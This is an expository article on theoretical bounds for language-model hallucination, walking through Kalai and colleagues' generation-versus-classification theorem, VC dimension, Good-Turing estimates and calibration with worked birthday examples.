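# Theoretical limits on separating correct outputs from plausible but false outputs in language models

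## What does it mean to split plausible text into valid and false?

A language model is a program that produces text by predicting which words are likely to follow one another. Some of its output is false but reads just like true output, which is usually called hallucination. Learning theorists have tried to prove how far anyone can prevent or detect it. They divide the plausible outputs a model could produce into valid statements and errors, and ask how well a learner can tell the two apart or produce only valid ones. A proof that a certain kind of training leads to errors does not show that no detector could find them, and neither that proof nor a proof that detection is impossible would show that every system must make errors.

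Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) illustrate the difficulty in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. In May 2025 they asked the open-source model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author. The prompt asked for the day and month only "if you know". On three attempts the model answered 03-07, 15-06 and 01-01, all of which are wrong because Kalai's birthday is in autumn.

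Nothing in the string 15-06 marks it as an error. It follows the requested format, it is a real date, and about one person in 365 has that birthday. Fluency comes from the patterns that true and false sentences share, so a model that has learned those patterns perfectly will write both equally well. *A practical risk framework for large language model use* explains to life scientists that such a model predicts plausible continuations and does not retrieve verified facts. The three dates contradict one another, so anyone who saw all of them would know that at least two were wrong, but someone who asked only once would not see the contradiction.

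### A language model as a probability distribution

In the theory, a language model is a probability distribution p̂ over strings, and generating text means drawing a string x at random with probability p̂(x). Real models build the string one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one), and the probability of the whole string is the product of the probabilities of each token given those before it. Kalai and colleagues reject the view of some critics that this procedure causes hallucination, because any distribution over whole strings also yields a distribution over next words, and people too speak one word at a time.

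In the first stage, pretraining, developers fit p̂ to a very large body of text, which the theory treats as a sample from a training distribution p. The standard measure of fit is the cross-entropy loss, the average of −log p̂(x) over strings x drawn from p. Suppose the text contains someone's true birthday. With natural logarithms, a model that gives the right date a probability of 1/365 has a loss of about 5.9 on it, and one that gives it a probability of 1/2 has a loss of about 0.7. A probability of zero would make the loss infinite.

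The loss is calculated only from strings that occur in the text. It has no term for falsehood, so a false sentence outside the text affects it only by taking up probability that the model could have given to sentences in the text. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, likewise says that pretraining supplies examples of fluent language without labels for true and false.

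Pretraining produces a base model. Developers then refine it through post-training, usually in part to reduce hallucinations. They often use reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements of sample answers to train the model to give the kind they prefer. Several of the best-known theorems concern base models, while the public mostly uses post-trained ones. The version of DeepSeek-V3 that gave the three birthdays came from a consumer app, so it illustrates hallucination but does not directly test a theorem about base models.

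### Valid outputs and errors

Let X be the set of plausible strings, meaning well-formed outputs that a model might produce. The theory divides X into a set V of valid outputs and a set E of errors, so that each string belongs to exactly one of them. An honest "I don't know" counts as valid.

For a question about one person's birthday, with a fixed date format and 29 February excluded, X contains 366 responses: 365 dates and "I don't know". The correct date and "I don't know" are valid, and the other 364 responses are errors. The generative error rate, p̂(E), is the probability that an output drawn from the model falls in E, the set of errors. A model that spreads its probability evenly over the 365 dates has an error rate of 364/365, or 99.7%. If it gives 90% of its probability to "I don't know" and spreads the other 10% evenly over the dates, the rate falls to just under 10%.

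By assumption, the training distribution gives no probability to E. This is a deliberate simplification, since real training text is full of mistakes. Horokh and Rizzo (2026) explain its purpose in *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, their notes on a lecture Kalai gave at MIT. If errors appear even when the training text is clean, bad data cannot be their only cause.

A hallucination is an error that is a plausible falsehood. E also includes other errors. Kalai and colleagues count "Greatings. How kan eye help?" as an error, although it asserts nothing false. "There are 3 L's in SPELL" is false, and anyone can check it against the word itself. A falsehood like this is called an intrinsic hallucination when it contradicts the user's prompt. A wrong birthday is an extrinsic hallucination because it contradicts the training data or the outside world. E includes both kinds.

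Gibberish lies outside X, and current models seldom produce it. To include it, one can add a third set for nonsense and count any output in that set as a mistake. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the journal version of the 2025 paper, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) note that their main theorem still holds after this change.

Definitions of hallucination vary more than a split into valid and false suggests. The Merriam-Webster entry that Kalai and Vempala (2023) quote in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* covers responses that are "false or misleading", and a misleading response may contain no false sentence. Other researchers apply the word to any output not grounded in the training data or the prompt. If the training text contains no errors, a false statement cannot be grounded in it, so a lower bound on the rate of false statements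 is also a lower bound on the rate of ungrounded ones.

The partition does not distinguish degrees of error. When Kalai and his co-authors asked ChatGPT about his doctoral dissertation, it named the right university, Carnegie Mellon, but gave the wrong title and a year that was off by one. The whole answer goes into E, as would a long biography with a single wrong date. They defend this by comparing it to ordinary learning theory, which analyses how to classify photographs as dogs or cats without deciding how to label a photograph of both. Their theorem holds for any division of plausible outputs into V and E, so they can prove it without settling what counts as true, though a particular model's error rate depends on the division.

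### Why spelling is learnable and birthdays are not

Deciding whether a string belongs to V or E is a binary classification problem. A learner takes examples labelled + or − and produces a classifier, a rule that assigns one of the two labels to any new example. The misclassification rate is the probability that the classifier mislabels an example drawn from a given distribution.

A classifier's error rate can depend heavily on the distribution of statements it is tested on. Suppose a statement is drawn at random from the 365 possible statements about one person's birthday. A classifier that rejects everything has learned nothing, but it is wrong only about 0.3% of the time, because only one of the 365 statements is valid. On an even mix of valid statements and errors, the same classifier is wrong half the time. Kalai and colleagues use an even mix in their Is-It-Valid problem, the basis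 of their theorem relating generation to classification.

The number of labelled examples a learner needs depends on how flexible its candidate rules are. The standard measure of flexibility is the VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, who introduced it in 1971. A class of rules shatters a set of examples if, for every possible way of labelling the examples + or −, some rule in the class produces that labelling. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class can shatter.

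A simple set of rules labels everyone aged t or over an adult and everyone younger a child, with one rule for each value of t. We can give any one person either label by changing t, but no value of t makes the younger of two people an adult and the older a child. The VC dimension is therefore 1, and a few labelled examples narrow down t considerably.

Spelling behaves more like the age rule than one might expect. If each candidate rule can be written in k bits, there are at most 2^k rules. A class needs 2^m different rules to shatter m examples, one for each labelling, so m cannot exceed k. A short description therefore guarantees a low VC dimension. The rule for English spelling is partly a long word list, but the list has a fixed length and settles the spelling of an unlimited amount of text, in which common words recur constantly. Horokh and Rizzo make the same argument for grammar, which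 has a shorter description than a table of birthdays and a lower VC dimension.

For birthdays, the natural class contains every possible way of assigning exactly one date to each person. Suppose there are N people and, for each of them, a statement that this person's birthday is 1 January. However we label these statements + or −, we can match the labels by giving everyone with a + the birthday 1 January and everyone with a − the birthday 2 January. Each person has exactly one birthday, so this assignment belongs to the class. Since this works for all 2^N patterns of labels, the VC dimension is at least N.

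If the class covers only those N people, the dimension is exactly N, because any larger set of statements would include two dates for the same person, and no rule in the class can label both +.

With ten people there are 1,024 patterns, and the class fits every one. A learner who has the correct labels for nine of the people still has no reason to accept or reject the statement about the tenth. OpenAI illustrates this with photographs of pets. Given enough labelled pictures, an algorithm can learn to tell cats from dogs, but no number of pictures labelled with the animals' birthdays will let it predict a new animal's birthday.

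However, the VC dimension describes the worst case, so it does not by itself predict how often a model will err. Models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong, because it appears many times in their training text and they can reproduce it without inferring it from a pattern. Deriving an error rate for facts with no pattern also requires assumptions about how the facts arise and how often the text repeats them. Kalai and colleagues assume that the correct answers are random and independent across prompts, and they measure repetition by the singleton rate, the fraction of prompts answered exactly once in the training data.

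### Generating, recognising and auditing

Separating valid text from errors can mean generating only valid text, recognising whether a given string is valid, or auditing a whole model to decide whether it could output any errors. A result about one of these three tasks need not apply to the others.

An example from Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, helps distinguish generating valid strings, recognising them and auditing a model's outputs. Let the valid strings be the even numbers. A generator succeeds if it outputs only even numbers, even if it produces only the multiples of 4. A recogniser must accept 6 and reject 9. An auditor receives a model's entire set of possible outputs, and should pass a model that produces the multiples of 4 and fail one that produces the multiples of 3, even though half of the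 second model's possible outputs are valid.

A model that always outputs "I don't know" never errs, so any theorem showing that generation is hard must include a requirement beyond avoiding errors, for instance that the model match the training distribution reasonably well or produce a wide range of valid outputs. A recogniser cannot avoid errors this way, because it has to classify strings that someone else chooses.

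An auditor can show that a model makes errors by finding one, but if the model can produce infinitely many strings, checking a finite number of them can't show that it makes none. With a perfect recogniser of valid strings, the auditor could check the model's possible outputs one by one, answering "no errors" until an error turned up and "errors" from then on. The answer would eventually be right and stay right, but if the model made no errors, the auditor could never be certain of that.

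Karbasi and colleagues use "hallucination detection" to mean auditing a whole model. Practical tools described by the same term, such as SelfCheckGPT (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023), mostly judge individual answers, so an impossibility proof for the audit does not automatically apply to them.

### Two research traditions

One body of work is statistical and studies how high the error rate must be when a model is trained on a finite sample of text. It uses older tools, including the VC dimension and an estimator of unseen events that I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. In 2018, Hanneke, Kalai, Kamath and Tzamos studied how to keep generative models from producing invalid output. In November 2023, Kalai and Vempala published lower bounds on hallucination for calibrated models, roughly those whose probabilities agree with observed frequencies. They extended that work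 to prompts and abstentions with Ofir Nachum and Edwin Zhang in September 2025, and the journal version appeared in April 2026. Miao and Kearns studied the predicted relationships empirically in 2025.

The other tradition ignores sample sizes and studies what a learner can achieve in the limit, which means being correct from some finite step onward, with no bound on when that step comes. Formally, a language is a set of strings, and here it represents all the statements that are true in one possible world. The learner has a list of candidate worlds and receives true statements from the actual one, in an order that an adversary chooses. E. Mark Gold introduced the framework in 1967 to study the identification of languages, and Dana Angluin developed it in 1979 and 1980. Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan adapted it to generation in 2024. Charikar and Pabbaraju, and separately Kalavasis,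 Mehrotra and Velegkas, soon studied how much of a language a generator can cover, and Karbasi and colleagues added the audit of a whole model in 2025.

Error rates are the main concern of the statistical work, but they long had no role in this second framework, because a generator counted as successful only if it eventually stopped making errors. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, July 2026) relaxed that condition. It allows a generator to keep making errors forever, as long as the long-run share of steps with errors stays below a set limit.

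## Why is generating valid text at least as hard as recognising it?

Computer scientists often compare the difficulty of two problems with a reduction, a procedure that turns any solution to the first problem into a solution to the second. The first problem is then at least as hard as the second. Kalai and colleagues compare generating text with recognising valid text by turning a language model into a recogniser. They prove that, apart from two correction terms, the model's error rate is at least twice the recogniser's. As far as they know, theirs is the first reduction to link classification to density estimation, which means fitting a probability distribution to unlabelled examples.

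We can turn a model into a recogniser by computing the probability that it would generate a given string and accepting the string as valid if that probability is above a threshold. Santosh Vempala, who presented the theorem of Kalai and colleagues in a talk, said roughly that a model that cannot distinguish valid text from invalid text will hallucinate. The theorem's correction terms deal with exceptions such as a model that always answers "I don't know".

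### The Is-It-Valid problem

Kalai and colleagues test the recogniser on an even mix of valid strings and errors. Toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, draw a valid string from the training distribution p. If it lands tails, pick one of the errors in E, each with the same chance. The recogniser receives the string without knowing how the coin landed and has to label it valid or not. With |E| standing for the number of errors, and X finite, the probability that the test produces a particular string x is

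D(x) = p(x)/2 if x is valid, and D(x) = 1/(2|E|) if x is an error.

This is the Is-It-Valid problem. A learner can train for it on labelled examples from the same mix, but pretraining does not provide such examples. If the problem is hard even with those labels, it is also hard for a recogniser built from a base model.

The recogniser made from a model p̂ accepts x if p̂(x) is greater than 1/|E| and rejects it otherwise. The threshold is the probability of drawing any particular error when the coin lands tails, so the recogniser accepts x only if the model is more likely to output x than that draw is to produce any one error. A false positive is an error that the recogniser accepts, and a false negative is a valid string that it rejects. The misclassification rate, err_iiv, is the total probability of either mistake under D.

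### The bound and its proof

Let err be the generative error rate, p̂(E). Let A be the set of strings above the threshold, which the recogniser accepts, and B the set of strings at or below it, which the recogniser rejects. The theorem is

err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ, where δ = |p̂(A) − p(A)|.

The first correction term is the number of valid strings divided by the number of errors. The second, δ, is the calibration gap, the difference between how often a string lands above the threshold when the model generates it and when it comes from the training distribution. Pretraining tends to keep δ small, because a model with a large gap could reduce its loss by rescaling its probabilities. The theorem assumes that the training distribution is error-free, but assumes nothing about how the model works or how it was trained.

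The proof treats the two kinds of mistake separately. Take an error x that the recogniser accepts. The test produces x with probability 1/(2|E|), while the model generates it with probability greater than 1/|E|, which is more than twice as much. Adding up over all the accepted errors gives

p̂(A ∩ E) ≥ 2·D(A ∩ E).

The left-hand side is the probability that the model generates an error above the threshold, and the right-hand side is twice the false-positive part of the misclassification rate.

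For the false negatives, recall that the test produces each valid string with half its probability under p. So 2·D(B ∩ V) = p(B ∩ V), and since p gives no probability to errors, this is the same as p(B), the share of training text that lands at or below the threshold. Every string is in either A or B, so the model and the training distribution differ on B by exactly as much as they differ on A, which is δ. Hence

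p(B) ≤ p̂(B) + δ = p̂(B ∩ E) + p̂(B ∩ V) + δ.

There are at most |V| valid strings in B, and the model gives each of them a probability of at most 1/|E|, so p̂(B ∩ V) cannot exceed |V|/|E|. This leaves

2·D(B ∩ V) ≤ p̂(B ∩ E) + |V|/|E| + δ.

Adding the two inequalities gives 2·err_iiv ≤ err + |V|/|E| + δ, and rearranging that gives the theorem.

The false negatives explain why even a calibrated model must make errors. Suppose a fifth of the training text consists of statements to which the model gives very low probability because it had no way to know them. If the model is calibrated, about a fifth of its output must also come from low-probability strings. When errors greatly outnumber valid strings, valid strings can make up only a little of that fifth, so nearly all of it consists of errors.

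Horokh and Rizzo check the theorem on a perfect model, where p̂ = p. The model never generates errors and its δ is zero, but its recogniser may still make mistakes because it rejects any valid string whose probability is at most 1/|E|. There are at most |V| such strings, so their total probability is at most |V|/|E|. The first correction term is therefore large enough to offset the recogniser's error.

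The factor of 2 could hardly be larger. On an even mix, a recogniser that has learned nothing is wrong half the time, and the corresponding model may be wrong almost all the time, so a larger factor would imply an error rate above 100%.

### The version with questions

People usually give a model a prompt, so Kalai and colleagues extend the theorem to pairs (c, r), where c is a prompt and r is a response. Prompts come from a distribution μ, and each prompt c has its own set of valid responses V_c and set of errors E_c. If the coin lands heads, the new test draws a prompt and a valid response from the training distribution. If it lands tails, the test draws a prompt from μ and an error uniformly from E_c.

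Some prompts have more possible errors than others. Let K be the smallest number of errors that any prompt has, and k the largest number of valid responses. The recogniser accepts a response if p̂(r | c) is greater than 1/K, and the bound becomes

err ≥ 2·err_iiv − k/K − δ.

The proof is almost the same as for the original theorem, which is the special case where the only prompt is empty. The test produces each accepted error, a pair of prompt c and a response, with probability μ(c)/(2|E_c|), which is at most μ(c)/(2K), while the model generates that pair with probability greater than μ(c)/K. Each prompt has at most k rejected valid responses, each with probability at most 1/K, so their total probability, averaged over the prompts, is at most k/K.

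This version assumes that the training text is a set of model dialogues whose prompts follow the same distribution as the prompts people later send. Kalai and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic and say that error rates may be even higher when it does not hold.

### A thousand birthdays

Suppose users ask a model for the birthdays of 1,000 people, all equally often, and every answer in the training distribution is the correct date. The model has learned 800 of the birthdays and always gets those right. For the other 200 people, it picks one of 365 dates at random. Each question has K = 364 wrong answers and k = 2 valid ones, the correct date and "I don't know", so the threshold is 1/364.

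The recogniser makes no mistakes about the 800 familiar people, since the model gives their correct dates a probability of 1 and the wrong dates a probability of 0. For each of the other 200, every date has a probability of 1/365, which is just below the threshold, so the recogniser rejects all 365 dates, including the correct one. It is therefore wrong only when the coin lands heads, so that the answer is valid, and the question is about one of these 200 people. This happens with probability 0.5 × 0.2, so the misclassification rate is 0.1.

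Only the 800 correct answers are above the threshold. The model generates one of them 80% of the time, and so does the training distribution, which makes δ zero. The bound is

2 × 0.1 − 2/364 − 0 ≈ 0.1945.

The true error rate is 0.2 × 364/365 ≈ 0.1995, because a random guess is right once in 365 attempts. The difference of about half a percentage point arises because the term k/K allows for two valid answers just below the threshold for all 1,000 people, whereas the model has one such answer for each of 200 people.

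The bound is much less informative if the model treats the 200 unfamiliar people differently.

| What the model does for the 200 people | Misclassification rate | δ | Lower bound | True error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks one of 365 dates at random | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1945 | 0.1995 |
| Answers "I don't know" | 0.1 | 0.2 | below 0 | 0 |
| Always gives the same wrong date for each person | 0.1003 | 0.2 | below 0 | 0.2 |
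| Gives the correct date half the time and one particular wrong date otherwise | 0.0003 | 0 | below 0 | 0.1 |

An error rate is never negative, so a lower bound below zero tells us nothing about it. In the second and third rows, everything the model generates is above the threshold but only 80% of the training answers are, so δ is 0.2 in both. One of these models never errs, and the other is wrong about all 200 people. A large calibration gap makes the bound uninformative whether the model is cautious or overconfident. In the journal version, Kalai and colleagues therefore claim only that generating valid outputs is harder than classifying them "for calibrated LLMs".

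In another check, Horokh and Rizzo consider a model that spreads its probability evenly over V. This model makes no errors, and its calibration gap δ is zero as long as V is smaller than E. They describe V as the training data, but a finite sample rarely contains every valid string. Suppose a model without prompts is trained on 800 of 1,000 equally common birthday statements and only repeats them. It also makes no errors, but its δ is 0.2, because statements it never generates make up a fifth of the training distribution.

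### Random errors and tempting errors

The Is-It-Valid problem draws errors uniformly, but a model's own errors are rarely a uniform sample. For example, ChatGPT gave the title of Kalai's dissertation as "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", which is wrong but in the right field. Most plausible dissertation titles are about other subjects. A recogniser could therefore reject nearly all the wrong titles and still accept the few that a model is likely to produce.

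The last row of the table is a case of this kind. In it, each of the 200 people has a namesake with a different birthday, and the model has learned both dates but not which belongs to whom. It gives each date a probability of one half, so its answers about these people are wrong half the time, and its overall error rate is 10%. Both probabilities are far above the threshold, so the recogniser accepts both dates.

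On the Is-It-Valid test, this recogniser accepts every correct date. Its only mistake is to accept the namesake's date, which is one of the 364 wrong dates that the test could draw for that person. Its misclassification rate is therefore ½ × 0.2 × 1/364, or about 0.03%. But it accepts every error that the model generates, so a low misclassification rate on random errors doesn't mean that the recogniser could filter the model's output.

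The theorem still holds here, because it only sets a minimum for the error rate, and that minimum happens to be uninformative. It would be false, though, if the test were changed to use the tempting errors. Suppose the test uses the namesake's date whenever the coin lands tails on one of the 200 people. The recogniser then accepts a wrong answer in a fifth of the tails cases, which raises the misclassification rate to 0.1. With δ still zero, the formula would give a minimum error rate of 0.1945, but the true rate is 0.1.

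The proof fails at the step about false positives, which requires the model to give each accepted error at least twice the probability that the test gives it. Uniform sampling guarantees this by spreading the test's probability thinly over all the errors. In the changed test, the namesake's date is as probable as it is in the model's output, so the requirement isn't met. Drawing errors uniformly lets Kalai and colleagues prove a bound for every model, but it also means that the misclassification rate can be a poor guide to how well anyone could detect a model's real mistakes.

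The objection matters little when the model knows nothing about a birthday. If the model guesses evenly among 365 dates, its errors are also uniform, and the bound is within half a percentage point of the true error rate. The objection matters more when the model has partial knowledge, such as the right field for a dissertation or the right pair of dates for two people with the same name.

The theorem shows that hard recognition leads to errors in generation. It has no converse, so it leaves open how many errors a model makes when recognition is easy. In the example of the namesakes, the recogniser is right 99.97% of the time and δ is zero, yet the model errs on a tenth of all questions. Recognition can also be easier than generation for other reasons. A proposed factorisation of a large number can be checked by multiplying the factors, but finding the factors may take far longer.

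### Questions with few wrong answers

The term k/K is small for birthdays because each question has hundreds of wrong answers. A true/false question has only one, so the threshold is 1/1. Since no probability can be greater than 1, the recogniser rejects everything. It misclassifies every valid answer but no errors, so its misclassification rate is exactly one half, however good the model is. With one valid answer, the bound is 2 × ½ − 1 − δ, which is never above zero. If "I don't know" also counts as valid, k is 2 and the bound is at most −1.

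Adding options shrinks the correction only gradually. A question with four options has three wrong answers, so the correction is 1/3, or 2/3 if abstaining is also valid. Kalai and colleagues avoid this problem by proving a separate theorem for multiple-choice questions with exactly one valid answer.

K is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any prompt, so adding a single true/false question to a million questions about birthdays would reduce K to 1 and make the bound useless for all of them. Applying the theorem only to the birthday questions avoids this problem. If those make up half of what people ask, and the model must err on at least 19% of them, it must err on at least 9.5% of all questions.

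### Could a different detector do better?

The recogniser in the theorem uses only the model's own probability for each string. Probability is an imperfect sign of truth, because a true statement in unusual words can have a low probability. Detectors can also use other information. A probe, for example, is a small classifier that uses a model's internal activations to predict whether an answer is correct.

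*Inside-Out* (2025) compares scoring methods that use only the model's token probabilities, like the recogniser in the theorem, with methods that can use the model's intermediate computations. For each question, it measures how often a method ranks a correct answer above an incorrect one. The results strongly indicate that the internal scores rank answers more accurately, which implies that models hold factual knowledge that their output probabilities do not fully reflect.

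*LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) used a probe of a model's activations to choose one of 30 answers the model had generated for the same question. This raised accuracy on every task. On TriviaQA, a trivia dataset, it made little difference where the model was already mostly correct. Where the model was mostly wrong, or divided its answers among several alternatives, the gain reached 30 to 40 percentage points in some cases. In these cases the model could generate the right answer, and its activations helped to identify it, but it usually generated something else.

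Later work disputes how much probes add. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) reviews contrary findings from 2025. According to one, predictors trained on various models' past answers did about as well as probes built for a particular model. According to another, when a model hallucinates because it has retrieved incorrect knowledge, its internal states look the same as when it answers correctly.

*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) argues that most of the supposedly hidden knowledge is already in the output. In its experiments, a model judges whether items are valid in a controlled task with exact labels, and its scores for "yes" and "no" are compared. The difference between the two scores ranked valid items above invalid ones with a ranking score of 0.887 to 0.980. A probe improved this by 0.076 for a 0.6-billion-parameter model, but by only 0.008 for an 8-billion-parameter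 one. The main fault was a misplaced cut-off between "yes" and "no". Moving it raised the smaller model's accuracy from 50% to 81% and the larger one's from 85% to 94%.

Even this result does not support the theorem's recogniser, which uses the model's probability of generating a statement and a fixed cut-off of 1/K. The difference between "yes" and "no" comes from asking the model to judge the statement. Both sides of the dispute therefore allow for a better detector than the one Kalai and colleagues analyse. Such a detector would not weaken their bound on the base model, which depends only on the model's own probabilities, but it could let a developer remove errors after the model has generated them.

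Limited memory puts a different constraint on detectors. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, study a simplified world in which every claim outside a finite list of known facts counts as false. The detector therefore only has to store the list. It gives each claim a score and accepts those above a threshold. Guo and Li calculate how many bits of memory this takes when the facts are a tiny fraction of all plausible claims.

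In Guo and Li's formula, a detector that accepts every fact and a fraction ε of false claims needs about log₂(1/ε) bits of memory per fact. That is about 6.6 bits when ε is 1%, and each halving of ε adds one bit. If the detector may also reject a tenth of the facts, it needs about 5.5 bits at 1%. The memory needed per fact grows without limit as ε approaches zero. The result covers any detector that applies a threshold to a score from the model, so they conclude that filtering the output afterwards only replaces one kind of error with another. This limit does not apply to a system that can look facts up in an external source.

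This matters for the theorem only where recognition is hard, which the theorem does not establish. In *Discussion of Why Language Models Hallucinate*, slides for a discussion at Stanford, Andy Haupt (2025) finds the case for small correction terms good but is less sure about the claim that classification is hard.

For arbitrary facts that are missing from the training data, the claim follows from a short argument in the supplement to the journal version by Kalai and colleagues. Suppose someone's birthday never appears in the training data and is equally likely to be any of 365 dates. Take any classifier that depends only on the training data, and let m be the number of dates it accepts for this person. The correct date is among them with probability m/365, so the classifier rejects it with probability 1 − m/365. It accepts a randomly chosen wrong date with probability m/365. On an even mix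 of the two, its expected misclassification rate is

½ × (1 − m/365) + ½ × m/365 = ½.

The number m cancels out, so no choice of which dates to accept can improve on a coin toss. This holds however the classifier makes that choice, so a probe does no better than a threshold on the model's probabilities. A detector with access to a register of births could do better, because it would have information that the training data lacks.

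## How often must a model err on facts that follow no pattern?

If the training data never mentions someone's birthday, a classifier that depends only on that data can do no better than a coin toss on it. How many errors this causes depends on how often such birthdays come up. In statistics, the missing mass is the probability that the next item drawn from a distribution is absent from the sample. Calculating it exactly requires knowing the whole distribution, but a method Good published in 1953 estimates it from the sample alone.

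### Counting what a sample has missed

Suppose ten documents each state one person's birthday. Three are about Ana, two about Ben, two about Cho, and one each about Dov, Eli and Fay. The Good-Turing estimate of the missing mass is the number of items that appear exactly once, divided by the sample size. Here it is 3/10, so we would estimate a roughly 30% chance that an eleventh document is about someone new.

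We can see why this works by taking out each document in turn and checking whether the other nine mention the same person. Taking out one of the documents about Ana leaves two others about her, but taking out the one about Dov leaves none, so Dov would be new to someone who had read only the other nine. This happens for three of the ten documents. Since all ten are independent draws from the same distribution, we can treat the document we take out as a fresh draw. The share of documents whose person appears only once therefore estimates how often someone who has read nine documents meets a new person in the tenth.

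The chance of meeting a new person after ten documents is slightly smaller, but the difference is at most 1/N, where N is the sample size. If an item has probability q, it appears exactly once in N draws with probability Nq(1 − q)^(N−1) and never appears with probability (1 − q)^N. Adding up over all items gives

expected Good-Turing estimate = Σ q(1 − q)^(N−1)

expected missing mass = Σ q(1 − q)^N.

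Subtracting the second line from the first leaves Σ q × q(1 − q)^(N−1). Because Nq(1 − q)^(N−1) is a probability, it cannot exceed 1, so q(1 − q)^(N−1) is at most 1/N. The values of q add to 1, so the difference lies between 0 and 1/N.

This argument works for any distribution, even if we do not know how many people exist. For example, with 1,000 equally common people and 1,000 documents, the expected missing mass is 36.77% and the expected estimate is 36.81%.

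The estimate from one small sample can still be far off. If a second document about Eli replaced the one about Dov, neither would appear exactly once, and the estimate would fall from 30% to 10%. Replacing one document changes the number of names that appear exactly once by at most two, so the estimate becomes steadier as the sample grows. Kalai and colleagues rely on a guarantee that David McAllester and Luis Ortiz published in 2003. With 99% probability, the estimate is within 1/N + 2.42√(ln 400/N) of the missing mass, where N is the number of documents. For ten documents this bound is more than 1, so it guarantees nothing, but for a million it is about 0.6 percentage points.

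### Treating the truth as random

A model that happened to output everyone's correct birthday would make no errors, whatever its training data contained. A lower bound on errors must account for such luck. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, STOC 2024) does so by treating the truth as random.

Their framework starts with a randomly chosen world that determines which plausible statements are true and how often each appears in text. The training data consists of N documents drawn independently from that world's text. Each document contains at most one statement of the kind under study, and every statement in the data is true. The learner sees the documents but not the world, and the bound must hold for most combinations of world and training data.

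The framework covers arbitrary facts and leaves out statements that follow from a rule, such as 17 < 252395. One example of an arbitrary fact comes from a post about a woman who ate a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday because of its good reviews. Someone who had not read the post could not work out its content from other posts.

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, point out that the framework counts a statement as true if the world's text could contain it, and has no separate notion of truth. For a model trained on a sample of Wikipedia, an error would be any statement absent from Wikipedia, even a correct one.

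Kalai and Vempala assume that true statements are sparse, meaning that false ones greatly outnumber them. Formally, |V| ≤ e^(−s)|E| for some number s, where V is the set of true statements and E is the set of false ones. For birthdays, there are 364 false statements for each true one, so s is about 5.9. Statements about lunches combine a person, a date, a food, a place and a reason, so the ratio of false to true ones is much larger.

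Their main assumption, called "regular facts", is that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, given the training data. The stronger of their two bounds also requires "regular probabilities", meaning that all unseen statements have the same expected frequency in text. The first assumption can hold when the second fails. For example, an unseen statement about a head of state may be no more likely to be true than one about a shopkeeper, but if it is true, it will appear in far more documents.

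We can build a world that meets both conditions by choosing the true statements at random from all the plausible ones, ranking them in random order, and making each one's frequency proportional to 1/rank^k. All true statements are equally common when k is 0, and they follow Zipf's law when k is 1, with the top statement twice as common as the second and three times as common as the third.

Birthdays do not quite meet the conditions. Once a document gives Ana's birthday as 3 March, the other 364 dates for Ana are certainly false, while each date for someone whose birthday has not appeared has one chance in 365 of being right. Kalai and Vempala allow for this difference with a looser condition, under which no unseen statement may be more than r times as likely to be true as the average unseen statement.

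If the training data contains the birthdays of 800 out of 1,000 people, 364,200 statements remain unseen, of which 200 are true, so the average chance of being true is 1 in 1,821. A given date for one of the 200 missing people has a 1 in 365 chance of being true, about five times the average, so r is about 5. Strictly, r has to be large enough for every training set that could arise, including one that omits a single person, for which it would be close to 1,000. Kalai and Vempala note that they could relax the condition to hold only with high probability.

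If many people had the same lunch in the same place every day, r would become prohibitively large, because some unseen statements about their lunches would be far more likely to be true than others. A model could learn these habits and make fewer errors.

### Miscalibration over whole statements

The bounds also depend on how well calibrated the model is. Kalai and Vempala measure calibration over statements rather than tokens, because the same fact can be worded in many ways. Trigram models, which predict each word from the two before it, are well calibrated over tokens but mostly produce gibberish.

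A model's miscalibration, Mis, is calculated by grouping the statements to which the model gives the same probability and replacing each statement's true frequency with the average for its group. Mis is half the sum, over all statements, of the absolute differences between these averages and the model's probabilities. In the version used for the bounds, each group covers a range of probabilities and holds a roughly equal share of the model's output.

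The earlier model has learned 800 of 1,000 equally common birthdays and guesses the other 200. It gives each known birthday a probability of 1/1,000, which matches its frequency in text. For the other 200 people, there are 73,000 possible pairings of a person with a date, and the model gives each a probability of 1/365,000. Only 200 of those pairings are true, each with a frequency of 1/1,000, so the average frequency across all 73,000 is also 1/365,000. The model therefore has zero miscalibration, even though almost 20% of its output is wrong.

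This measure is stricter than the calibration gap δ, which checks only the total probability of the statements above one threshold. Suppose the same model states 400 of the known birthdays three times as often as the other 400. All 800 are still above the threshold and still make up 80% of its output, so δ is zero. But the first 400 now make up 60% of the output and the other 400 make up 20%, when each set should make up 40%, so the miscalibration is 0.2. If each group contains only statements with exactly the same probability, δ cannot exceed the miscalibration.

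This kind of calibration may be impossible to measure in practice, because someone would have to recognise every wording of every fact. Kalai and Vempala suggest testing it on artificial data in which each fact has a standard form.

### Two bounds for a world without patterns

Let m be the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data, divided by N. Kalai and Vempala call this the monofact estimate. Let γ be the allowed probability that the bound fails. They write this probability as δ, but it is unrelated to the calibration gap.

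If the world has regular facts and regular probabilities, then with probability at least 1 − γ,

err ≥ m − Mis − 3e^(−s)/γ − √(6 ln(6/γ)/N).

If it has regular facts only, the bound becomes

err ≥ m − Mis − 3Ne^(−s)/γ − √(6 ln(6/γ)/N).

The only difference is the factor N in the third term. When some unseen statements are up to r times as likely to be true as the average, this term is also multiplied by r. The stronger bound gains the same factor if the expected frequencies vary as much.

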